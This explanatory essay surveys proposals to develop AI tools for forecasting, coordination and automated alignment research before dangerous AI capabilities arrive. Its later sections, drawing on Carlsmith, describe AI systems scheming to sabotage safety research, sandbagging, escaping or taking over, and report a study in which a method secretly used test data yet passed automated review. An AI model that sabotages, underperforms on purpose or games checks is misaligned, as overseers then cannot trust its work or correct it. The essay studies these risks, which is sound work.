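# AI tools for better reasoning, strategy and safety research: the case for developing them first

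## What do these proposals ask for, and why?

Differential intellectual progress means putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. Since 2024 a small group of researchers has applied the idea to artificial intelligence. They want people to build certain AI applications early, such as tools for forecasting, judgement, philosophy, negotiation and safety research, so that these are in use before more dangerous AI abilities arrive. They are concerned with existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They write most about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will.

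Much of this writing uses "epistemics" to mean how people, institutions or AI systems form beliefs, and how reliably they arrive at true ones. "AI for epistemics" covers making AI systems give more truthful answers and building AI tools that help users reach true beliefs.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an earlier version in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential from being developed. In a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, someone would evade a ban, and with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people could affect how fast different technologies are developed, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial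 ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, this would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons.

Ten years later, in writing about the risks of advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea beyond technology, because they thought a good outcome also depended on solving problems in decision theory and value theory. Their definition, which Michael Aird quotes alongside Bostrom's in a 2020 piece for Convergence Analysis, is "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Applied to AI, this meant that work on safety should outpace work on capability. The reason, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, is that capability research alone is enough to produce an unsafe system, while a safe one needs both capability and safety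 research, so advancing capability by itself adds to the risk. Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc" (2023) is a similar idea, which Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes as developing defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies ahead of harmful ones.

### What changes when AI does the work

In 2012 the advice was for human researchers and funders to take up some problems before others. The recent authors expect much of the research to become AI labour, meaning research, analysis or other cognitive work that AI systems do instead of people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and intellectual development into years or months. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2025) predicts that AI systems will do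 a growing share of important work, and at some point probably a clear majority. If that is right, the choice of which problems get attention becomes a choice about what to use AI labour for.

The idea has changed considerably since 2002, when Bostrom listed superintelligence as a whole among the technologies worth hastening. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and help build defences against other threats. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk in the world today. They want AI's advice early and its dangerous abilities later, so they sort abilities within AI as Bostrom sorted technologies.

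The proposals also emphasize one half of Bostrom's recipe, speeding up helpful technology. The *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) includes slowing dangerous AI in its portfolio but describes it as less promising. When being first brings large rewards, a developer who holds back leaves an opening for a competitor, and people who are earnestly building a technology will resist attempts to delay it. Anyone can speed up a useful tool without asking permission. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't slow the dangerous work, so the plan succeeds only if the helpful tools advance fast enough to arrive in time.

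### The main texts

Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas: Epistemics* (January 2024) opened the series. It lists projects people could start, such as an organisation that uses AI to investigate important questions, and appears on the site of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* followed in August 2024 and explains why the area matters and which work might last. According to the EA Forum's page on differential progress, Cotton-Barratt announced the winners of an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy that October.

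Three texts came out in March 2025. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, listed a series of "grand challenges" that fast technological progress would bring, and argued that people cannot leave all of them for later AI systems to solve. Days later, Vaintrob, also of Forethought, and Cotton-Barratt published their essay. The Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on it. Their essay is the most direct call to action of the three. They think that perhaps 30 per cent of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, and that more than half could sensibly do so once the tools matter a great deal. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for using frontier AI labour to make AI safe.

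At the end of 2025, the Forethought writers turned to nearer-term and more concrete questions. In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Oliver Sourbut asked how AI will first become a big deal. On 25 December they published the first of several "design sketches", which describe products that near-term AI could power. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (February 2026) gathers these sketches into a series. The tools they describe range from one that checks a public speaker's track record to one that monitors a secret agreement.

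These proposals come from a small circle of people. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thank Finnveden, Carlsmith, MacAskill and Moorhouse for comments and conversations. Agreement between the texts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if strangers had written them.

### Unforced errors

Finnveden argues in the August 2024 essay that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from unforced errors, a tennis term for points a player loses mostly through their own mistakes. In Finnveden's view, the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI to take over, but many people underestimate the risk. This suggests that if a takeover happens, it will probably be because people who could have prevented it misjudged the danger and went ahead. Finnveden says the same of extinction. A few people might want it, but Finnveden strongly suspects that everyone else would be capable of stopping them.

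Finnveden says his own probability of AI takeover "would more than halve" if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (Beliefs are well calibrated if, for instance, things given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.) This is a personal estimate of the proportional fall in risk, not of how high the risk is to begin with. Someone who shared the judgement would go from 20 per cent to below 10, or from 2 per cent to below 1.

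The estimate also measures the benefit of solving the problem completely. It compares the world Finnveden expects with one in which people judge the risk well, and no forecasting tool will bring that about alone. A tool that gives good answers helps very little if officials ignore them. In an earlier list, Finnveden accounts for this by referring to analysis that is both excellent and trusted.

A sceptic can easily grant the claim about motives, but the claim that powerful people underestimate the risk of takeover is harder to check. Forecasters cannot practise on takeovers, and there is no record of right answers against which to score a minister or a chief executive. Whether these people underestimate the risk also depends on how large it is, which is disputed. A reader who thinks takeover very unlikely will find few errors to correct, and would have to base the case for these tools on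 other dangers or on their everyday benefits.

Finnveden also sees a benefit to moral thinking. AI might help people picture what a moral principle would lead to in practice, or find the factual disagreements behind a moral disagreement. This part of the case does not depend on any particular estimate of takeover risk.

In the January 2024 list, Finnveden argues for starting now because nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse these problems before it has the abilities that cause them. Good advice on whether to release a system, for example, is useless after the release. An obvious objection is that better AI will later make better tools, and Finnveden calls AI's future help one of the best arguments against working on such questions today.

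### Why early choices might last

The case for starting early is stronger if early choices persist. Finnveden gives several reasons to think they do, but considers these reasons less solid than the argument that the work is important.

One reason is that good and bad epistemics reinforce themselves. People often choose to learn the truth when the choice is presented clearly enough, but they have to judge which methods lead towards it, and people who start with poor judgement will judge the methods poorly too. Finnveden's January 2024 list gives the example of personal AI assistants. Many people will probably let an assistant filter what they read, and some will ask it to protect them from being persuaded of views they find reprehensible. If one of those views is correct, they may never come to accept it. Finnveden worries more about ethics and other parts of philosophy, where there is little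 ground truth (an independent record of the right answer) to correct mistakes. In *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut (2026) hope that good epistemics can reinforce itself too. If it becomes easy to see who is trustworthy, they think society might settle into "an equilibrium which rewards honesty".

Another reason is that people accept a truth-seeking method more readily before they know what it will conclude. Finnveden calls this a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it. Today nobody knows for certain which side AI-based analysis will support on many disputed questions, and each camp, if it believes its own claims, should expect the analysis to support them. So both camps might now agree to give the method some weight. After the results are known, the losing side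 has a motive to call the method unreliable.

Finnveden suggests a non-partisan government agency to advise on AI policy, modeled on the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on figures from the executive branch. Such an agency would need years to earn a reputation, which is another reason to begin early.

However, people already have opinions about the political leanings of today's chatbots, so the veil of ignorance is thinner than the argument requires. An agreement to respect a method is also fairly weak when people dislike the results. The point about self-reinforcement seems stronger for institutions and habits than for software, which companies replace every few months.

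Finnveden also admits to guessing about what AI companies will do. He can imagine companies that keep working to make their systems good at forecasting and strategic analysis, and share those abilities with other institutions. He can just as easily imagine companies that use their systems almost entirely for technical research. He notes that he may be able to imagine both only because of his own ignorance.

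### Rivals who know the risk

Even if the tools work and everyone ends up with accurate beliefs, rival companies or states might still race. Each may see the danger and go ahead because the other will. Bostrom raised a version of this problem in 2002, when he asked whether the world would be safer if most countries banned a destructive technology and less scrupulous ones developed it anyway.

A small example with invented numbers shows when better beliefs help and when they aren't enough. Two developers each choose to wait or race. If both wait, each gets 3. If only one races, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Whenever at least one developer races, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0 instead, so the expected payoffs in those cases are multiplied by (1 − *p*).

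| A developer's choice | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, if *p* = 10% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Race, if *p* = 10% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Wait, if *p* = 50% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Race, if *p* = 50% | 2.5 | 1 |

At a 10 per cent risk, each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 per cent, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to wait if it can count on the other to wait. The game changes at a risk of 40 per cent, above which 5(1 − *p*) is less than 3. If the true risk is above 40 per cent and the developers believe it is below, correcting their beliefs does a great deal of good, and Finnveden's argument fits this kind of case. Even then, racing is still the best response to a rival who races. And if the true risk is 10 per cent, accurate beliefs will not stop either developer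 from racing, even though the rest of the world would share the catastrophe and has no say in the decision.

*Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay broadly in favour of AI advisers, concedes that beliefs may also fail to converge. Some groups may listen to cautious AI models while others race forward, which the essay warns would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A single confident rival is enough to make cooperation fail.

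This is why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list coordination tools alongside the epistemic ones. They hope that automated negotiation could help companies and nations "find and commit to mutually desirable alternatives to racing", and that AI could help to verify treaties and perhaps enforce some of their terms. In the example, verification would be enough in the 50 per cent case, since each side would wait if it could see the other waiting. The 10 per cent case also needs an agreement with penalties large enough to make racing the worse choice.

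On a Forethought podcast in 2025, Vaintrob sketched how such a check could work. One state wants to prove that it is not using a data centre for something both sides have forbidden, without revealing what the centre is doing. The other state supplies an AI system that it trusts. The system inspects everything, reports only whether the first state is keeping to the agreement, and is then reset so that it retains nothing it saw. Both sides would need a way to confirm that the reset had erased everything. Vaintrob granted that verification is probably still a problem and was "quite worried about adoption" of coordination tools in general.

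The reply to the racing objection therefore depends on tools that rivals would have to trust with their secrets and adopt while already racing. Finnveden's estimate still holds, but only for the part of the risk that comes from misjudgement. Reducing the part that comes from competition would depend on treaties, inspectors and whatever AI can do to help them.

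## Which AI abilities should come first, and how could they be sped up?

Developing helpful AI abilities before dangerous ones requires a way to tell them apart. In the August 2024 essay, Finnveden draws three contrasts for this purpose.

### Three contrasts

Finnveden compares how well an AI system can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything at all. He wants systems to be much more persuasive when arguing for true conclusions than for false ones, because he thinks people are usually better off believing true things.

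Another contrast is between understanding the world and building new technologies. Understanding includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. Building includes programming, AI research, biological research and robotics. Finnveden fears that new technologies will cause accidents, mainly AI takeover, or that people will misuse them, mainly to make biological weapons. Better understanding could reduce both dangers. He suspects, but is not confident, that it is good for AI's ability to understand the world to develop ahead of its ability to build technologies.

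He also compares the knowledge developers can use with the knowledge an AI system could use for its own aims. A system trained to predict share prices might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but the company that trained it would see only the predicted prices. If the system had hostile aims, its hidden abilities could take people by surprise. Even if it were harmless, people could use its full ability only for goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to check that a listener has changed their mind than that the new belief is true, and easier to check that a technology works than that a forecast of its dangers is right. So if developers cannot extract a system's knowledge, AI will still tend to become more useful for persuasion and engineering than for finding the truth and forecasting dangers.

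This is why Finnveden, in a January 2024 list, prefers work that draws out abilities a model already has over work that gives it new ones. An example is scalable oversight, in which people use AI help to check AI work that they could not check alone. If a system has to break its argument into steps, people can spot-check some of them, then accept well-supported claims and distrust bare assertions.

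### Can understanding advance without building?

Finnveden gives four reasons to think so. Building usually offers better feedback, since a program either runs or fails. Precise mathematical models are easier to make in technical work and more useful there. Technical problems also tend to be specialised, while understanding something like a political crisis takes messy evidence from many fields. And political bias is less of a problem in technical work. Finnveden grants exceptions to all four, but argues that the reasons hold often enough for different methods to suit the two kinds of work. This may make it possible to advance one ahead of the other.

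The point about feedback doesn't fit his own main example well. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on tools for strategic awareness, describes forecasting as a field with clear feedback, because developers can score predictions once events settle the questions. Scenario planning lacks this feedback, since nobody can tell before 2030 whether a scenario about 2030 is informative.

Finnveden describes a similar split in future forecasting systems. AI systems could write, answer and settle huge numbers of questions about the next day's news, and a forecasting model could learn from the results. Questions about events one to twelve months away would produce fewer results, but enough to show which kinds of reasoning work. For anything more than a year away, there would be no results to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what had worked on the shorter-range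 questions. Short-range forecasting may therefore improve about as easily as programming, while the long-range judgement that matters most for existential risk is likely to lag.

The point about specialisation has a different problem, which is that a model good at combining messy evidence can use that skill for many purposes, including dangerous ones. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a 2025 guide from a career-advice organisation, warns that better forecasting could make AI systems better at planning, which could help them disempower humans.

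The political reason is stronger. Finnveden expects that people may need different kinds of AI help to judge whether code has a back door than to judge what a US-China deal would lead to. Methods that correct for political bias would probably do little for robotics. The four reasons make some separation plausible, but they don't show how much progress in understanding would carry over to building.

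### What to build

The two favourite projects in Finnveden's January 2024 list need no new AI ability. One is an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions. Finnveden compares it to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its research openly enough for others to check. By using AI to review literature and build models, the new organisation could do this kind of research on many more topics.

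The other favourite is legislation against bad persuasion. A law might require AI content paid for by political campaigns to cite sources, or to take the same position with every user. It might also ban companies from paying to change what another company's chatbot tells people. Finnveden is unsure what such a law should look like. In the August essay, he adds that a law against AI falsehoods could be used to push political agendas.

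Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider a broader set of tools, which they group into three clusters. Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and what they could do about it. An AI fact-checker, for example, could check claims and rate other AI systems for truthfulness. Coordination-enabling tools help groups with different interests act together. Risk-targeted tools deal with a particular danger, such as a screening system that stops someone from making a new pandemic virus. This cluster also includes automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to do research on making AI safe. On the podcast, Vaintrob called risk-targeted tools "slightly the cop-out cluster" because they include whatever people working on existential risk already think is important.

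Vaintrob's main example of a coordination tool was automated negotiation. Human negotiators can get through only a few rounds, because each new proposal takes research, discussion and perhaps a vote. If each side gave its preferences to an AI delegate, the delegates could work through a very large number of proposals and return a promising one for people to accept or reject. They could also handle more parties and more issues, which would leave more room for trades. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds a neutral AI mediator that receives each side's private information. It also describes two hard problems: mathematical results show that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and the security needed for high-stakes talks does not exist yet.

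The February 2026 sketches describe two epistemic tools. One is "ambient superforecasting", named after the most accurate human forecasters. A user could ask how good British AI will be in two years, and the system would turn this into several precise questions, look up how often similar things have happened, search for other evidence and return probabilities with an explanation. Forethought considers a basic version already feasible.

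"Scenario planning on tap" would start from a situation and a proposed action. AI models would play the main actors while a "game master" model judged the effects of their decisions. After hundreds of runs, the system would report how often each outcome occurred and what it depended on. Forethought concedes that a bias in the game master would distort all the results, and that the results might only be coherent stories. The tool could still show its users possibilities they had missed.

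### Four levers

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build valuable tools fairly soon after they become possible, so they do not hope to bring any important tool forward by decades. They think outside effort might gain only weeks or a few months for profitable or fashionable tools, but many months or even years for tools that are harder to imagine or that few companies have a reason to build. 80,000 Hours compares this to the delay with mRNA vaccines. Scientists had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020.

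Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think learning algorithms are a poor place to intervene, because better algorithms usually help every application at once. They suggest four other ways to intervene.

Better data and task evaluation could speed up the development of these abilities. Developers could collect records of past mistakes to train systems that help people avoid new ones. Researchers could save their working notes and conversations for AI systems to learn from. Good tests give developers a target and can let a system practise without human graders, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. However, training a system to do well on a test may also improve its other abilities, so the best tests for this purpose are those with little spillover.

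Forecasting data can be fiddly. The quick way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened, but a model may have read about them in training. It may also find an old news article that has since been updated with the outcome. Finnveden mentions a research team that solved the second problem by allowing only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut its system off from most of the web. He suggests training models on text in date order, which would give developers many versions of a model, each with knowledge up to a different date. A company would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, so he wants small trials first to check that it does not make models worse. Vaintrob suggests using obscure events, such as developments in a tiny city, that are less connected to everything else a model has read.

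Another way to speed up AI abilities is to improve scaffolding, the software built around a model, and post-training, the further training of a general model for particular tasks. A forecasting scaffold, for example, might make a model look for similar past cases before it gives a probability. Vaintrob recalled that a late 2023 paper from the research group Epoch found such improvements could fairly easily match the benefit of using 5 to 30 times as much computing power in the original training.

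Another way to speed up an AI application is to give it more computing power, or compute. Once AI systems do most research, a company will be able to change its research priorities by moving compute from one subject to another. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want company leaders, governments and other influential people to support the important applications before then. Building this support takes a while, and Vaintrob said on the podcast that people may later wish they had started sooner.

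The last way to speed up these abilities is to remove barriers to adoption, for example with a better interface, stronger privacy or a trusted brand. Cost can also be a barrier. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), on collective epistemics, describes a tool that highlights misleading rhetoric as people read. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. If the tool makes five calls to a model for each sentence, at 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per call, an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. At 2025 prices this would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, which is too expensive for everyday reading but cheap per reader for a text with thousands of readers.

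Another tool in the series rates public figures on whether their claims were accurate, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. Forethought estimates that rating one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. It worries more about whether people would use and trust the ratings, especially since anyone rated poorly has a reason to attack the tool or sue its makers. The first users of forecasting and scenario tools will probably be governments and companies, and Forethought notes that someone inside the organisation has to risk their reputation by backing the new tool.

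### Changing the order

Small speed-ups matter most when they change which ability arrives first. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in month 18 and its safeguard in month 20. Work on the safeguard brings it forward to month 16. Some of that work also helps people build the dangerous capability, which then arrives in month 17, one month after the safeguard.

The speed-up minus the spillover must exceed the original gap. Here 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than the gap of 2. The table shows the results for other invented numbers.

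| Speed-up (months) | Spillover (months) | Safeguard arrives | Danger arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Month 20 | Month 18 | Danger leads by 2 months |
| 4 | 1 | Month 16 | Month 17 | Safeguard leads by 1 month |
| 4 | 2 | Month 16 | Month 16 | Both arrive together |
| 2 | 1 | Month 18 | Month 17 | Danger leads by 1 month |
| 2 | 3 | Month 18 | Month 15 | Danger leads by 3 months |

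With a speed-up of two months and a spillover of one month, the danger still comes first, but people are exposed to it for one month instead of two. So the work can be worth doing even if it doesn't change the order. If the spillover is larger than the speed-up, the work leaves people worse off.

A safeguard has to arrive before the danger, and early enough for people to put it to use. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make a similar point about systems that other people must build on top of a new capability. If a safeguard takes two months to install, a lead of one month is too short, and the speed-up minus the spillover would have to exceed four months instead of two. Even a successful project may bring the danger closer, which leaves less time for every other kind of preparation. Nobody knows the dates in advance, so a funder can only improve the odds that a safeguard will be ready in time.

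### Could this speed up AI in general?

Some people oppose anything that brings very advanced AI closer. In their appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt respond to this objection differently for different tools. They expect a negotiation tool, which is peripheral to AI progress, to have a very small net effect on it. The tool might add to the excitement that draws in investment, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Methods that automate research in one field may help to automate others, so for automated research they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against what people could have done with the extra time before very advanced AI arrived.

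80,000 Hours adds that companies are already spending billions of dollars on general AI, so a small project will hardly change the overall pace. It also advises people to choose safer tools, such as fact-checkers, over ones that rely on strategic planning or persuasion.

The reply is convincing for a fact-checker or a negotiation tool. It is weaker for automated safety research, which may do the most to prevent AI takeover but is also more useful to people who want to automate other AI research. The point about excitement is less settled than the appendices suggest. On the podcast, Moorhouse called hype an underrated driver of technology and suggested starting a bubble around a useful application, which Vaintrob found "totally plausible". Finnveden also wants demonstrations impressive enough to make AI companies and governments invest. If hype is strong enough to help these tools, some of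 it could spread to AI in general.

### Could better models overtake the work?

The opposite worry is that the work will make no difference, because companies will build the same tools or a new general model will make them unnecessary. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that this often happens, as when deep learning made an earlier generation of translation software obsolete. They add that investors may leave an area when a charity enters it.

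Finnveden has two tests for work that might last. The first is that a project should become more useful as compute grows. This follows from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. The second test is whether companies already have strong reasons to do the work. Finnveden would leave better AI agents and general methods for training models on synthetic data to those companies.

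A system that writes forecasting questions and later looks up the answers passes both tests, since more compute means more questions to train on. Finnveden worried in 2024 that models were not quite good enough to make this easy. He also recommends experiments on which arguments and kinds of AI help lead people to the truth. These experiments are more urgent than they look because researchers have to ask people about the future and wait for the answers. They may later be able to test an AI system that knows nothing of recent years, but they cannot easily find people who know nothing of them.

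Scaffolding does worst on these tests, and the appendices also favor good datasets over scaffolding made for one model. But Vaintrob argues that even a boost lasting only until the next model could be very valuable if it comes while people face a serious problem. When AI progress is fast, having a negotiation tool one month earlier could mean having a much better one. Early tools can also produce data or speed up research that helps later tools. The case for short-lived work depends on good timing, though, and nobody can predict which months will be critical.

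People can also choose tools that the market neglects. 80,000 Hours expects companies to build forecasting systems for financial trading but sees much less commercial pressure for tools that help people reason about ethics.

The two objections partly offset each other. If companies would have built a tool a few weeks later anyway, building it now does little good but also does little to speed up AI. The worst project would produce a tool that is soon obsolete and methods that spread to more dangerous work.

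### How many people should do this?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want about 30 per cent of the existential-risk field to focus on this now, for two main reasons. They argue that many people can build different tools at the same time, whereas people who work on policy often compete for a few important opportunities for influence. They also think that directing AI labour will often achieve more than doing technical research directly. On the podcast, Vaintrob called the 30 per cent figure loose and guessed that it would mean at least five times as many people as were then working in the area.

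80,000 Hours draws heavily on their essay but asks for much less, perhaps a few hundred more people. It thinks some of this work will have very little impact and some could do harm, and it considers the field too immature to recommend widely. There are also few jobs to apply for, so many of those people would have to start their own projects.

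## Can AI labour keep safety ahead of capability?

AI labour that could make AI safer could also make it more capable, and companies have strong commercial reasons to use it to increase capability. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith uses a simple model to work out what would have to happen for safety to stay ahead.

### The frontier and the safety range

The model comes from an earlier essay in the same series, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, and places all AI systems on one scale of capability. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. The developer's "safety range" extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer needs to keep the frontier inside the range.

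Carlsmith names three "security factors" that affect whether AI labour can keep safety ahead of capability. Safety progress extends the range of AI capabilities that developers can build safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a new system would be. Capability restraint means slowing or limiting the development of more capable AI when safety requires it.

AI labour could strengthen all three. It could speed up alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and it could secure computer networks against rogue AI. It could also run tests for dangerous behaviour, forecast risks, help rivals negotiate and design ways to monitor AI chips. Carlsmith also lists military enforcement, which he considers one of the scariest uses.

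He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. In the safety loop, developers use systems they can already run safely to strengthen the security factors, which lets them safely run a more capable system and use it to strengthen those factors further. The safety loop can outpace the capability loop if the range of systems developers can run safely grows faster than the frontier advances. It can also restrain the capability loop by helping people hold the frontier back.

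A made-up example shows why it matters who does the safety work. Suppose the frontier starts at 10 and AI labour raises it by 10 per cent a month, while the safety range starts at 12 and human researchers add half a point a month. The frontier leaves the range in month 4. Halving the frontier's growth rate postpones this to month 13. If the frontier keeps growing by 10 per cent a month but AI labour makes the range grow by 8 per cent, the frontier still leaves the range in month 10. The range stays ahead for good only if it grows at least as fast as the frontier.

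Carlsmith notes that holding the frontier back also stalls the safety loop, because safety researchers have to make do with the AI systems they already have.

### The sweet spot

If developers can manage only a limited slowdown, Carlsmith suggests using it in a "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve the security factors radically but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. An earlier pause would mostly give human researchers more time, while a later one would involve working with systems that could take over if they tried.

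There may be no sweet spot, because AI might become able to overpower people before it can help them much. Progress might also be so fast that the sweet spot is brief, or developers might not notice they had reached it. Better precautions would widen the sweet spot. Different tasks may have different sweet spots, so AI might safely help negotiators before it can safely help alignment researchers.

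The idea could easily become an excuse to race now and promise to stop later. Carlsmith accepts that people would be right to doubt such a promise, because years of racing build momentum. He also thinks early slowdowns might make later ones easier by giving governments and companies practice at coordinating.

To build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), a developer will probably have to leave the sweet spot eventually. People would then depend on AI systems choosing not to take over, so alignment research would have to make those systems' motives trustworthy first.

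### Can people check the research?

Carlsmith has three basic worries about this plan. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Power-seeking AI systems may sabotage safety work while doing other work properly. Any system capable enough to help may also be able to do dangerous things, such as escape or take over, so people would need to have aligned it already.

Carlsmith's next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), responds to these worries. His goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

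He argues that this is a better goal for human researchers than aligning a superintelligence directly. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, but a much weaker system might too, so building an MVP can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence. If people can align a superintelligence, they can also build an MVP first and then have its help. The argument doesn't show that people can build an MVP at all.

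Much depends on how people judge the results, and Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A precise measure improves | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether an audit can find a model's hidden aims |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Judging an overall plan for a system nobody has built |

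He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging experimental science. Experiments on AI models also run at computer speed, and researchers can look inside the models. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people in philosophy and futurism disagree persistently and have no experiment that would settle their disputes in time.

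He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question with a known answer, and see whether an uninformed judge reaches the right answer. They could also train a model on easy problems and check its work on medium ones, for evidence of how far to trust it on problems too hard for anyone to check.

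Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies face similar problems in capability research. Models that cheat on tests hinder that work too, so companies will work hard to prevent cheating. But mistakes in capability research are usually less serious. A failed training run wastes money, but if the case for releasing a dangerous system is flawed, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau, of the UK's AI Security Institute, are less hopeful about the checking. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Optimising AI systems to satisfy reviewers tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. These mistakes may also differ from human ones, and some AI arguments may be too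 hard for anyone to judge.

They also warn that AI systems with the same training may make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20 per cent of the time, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the reviewers always miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's solution. Experiments with planted mistakes show how well people find the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, but provide much less evidence about how well they find mistakes that only an AI system would make.

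### What automated researchers have done

An experiment from August 2026 shows how far AI had progressed at the easier kind of work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent devised further training for a model to try to reduce one known fault, such as deception, flattery or obeying "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

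The experimenters also asked 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The agents' best methods beat the human ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that they may not need expert guidance on this kind of task.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because it sets their best methods against ideas that the humans had only one chance to get right. People had already identified the faults and built tests to measure them, so this was close to what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research. The result supports his optimism about the work that is easiest to check, but it is little evidence that AI can decide which faults matter in a future system or judge whether that system is safe.

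Checking was not simple, even with clear measures. The paper describes a form of cheating in which a method breaks the rules, such as by secretly using the test data, but still passes the automated review before it runs.

### AI systems that sabotage the work

This becomes harder if AI systems are "scheming", which means deceiving people as part of a plan to gain power. A manager needs stricter checks for an employee who wants the company to fail than for one who makes honest mistakes. A scheming system could also hold back its best ideas, and a reviewer who sees only mediocre research may not realise the system could have done better.

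Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The earliest AI systems good enough for the work may not scheme, especially if they resemble current models, which he thought in 2025 were very unlikely to be scheming. If they would scheme by default, researchers may be able to detect and prevent it. Failing that, people could use research from systems they suspect of scheming, as long as they can check it thoroughly, draw out the systems' full ability and block other dangerous actions. He says this last option "should scare us" and would want to look for a different plan first.

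Carlsmith adds that a research assistant may not need long-term goals. A system that does one limited task at a time, with people judging each step, could contribute to a long project without caring how it turns out. Some people think that any AI able to do serious science would start to reflect on what it wants and turn against humanity. Carlsmith notes that this is a strong prediction, since it means no AI could do serious science without scheming.

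### Buying time

Carlsmith's practical worries are that the abilities needed for safety work will arrive much later than those needed to automate capability research, that too little time will remain, and that companies will invest too little. Alignment is a young field with few good examples to train AI on, and adapting AI to it will take a lot of tedious work. He has no answer to these problems except that people have to supply the money, computing power and effort, and slow AI development enough to use them.

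Anthropic is trying a small version of this as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait could grow over time, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

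The wait does not apply to safety research, so in Carlsmith's terms it interrupts the capability loop and leaves the safety loop running. Anthropic will have to decide what counts as safety research, though, and some work serves both safety and capability.

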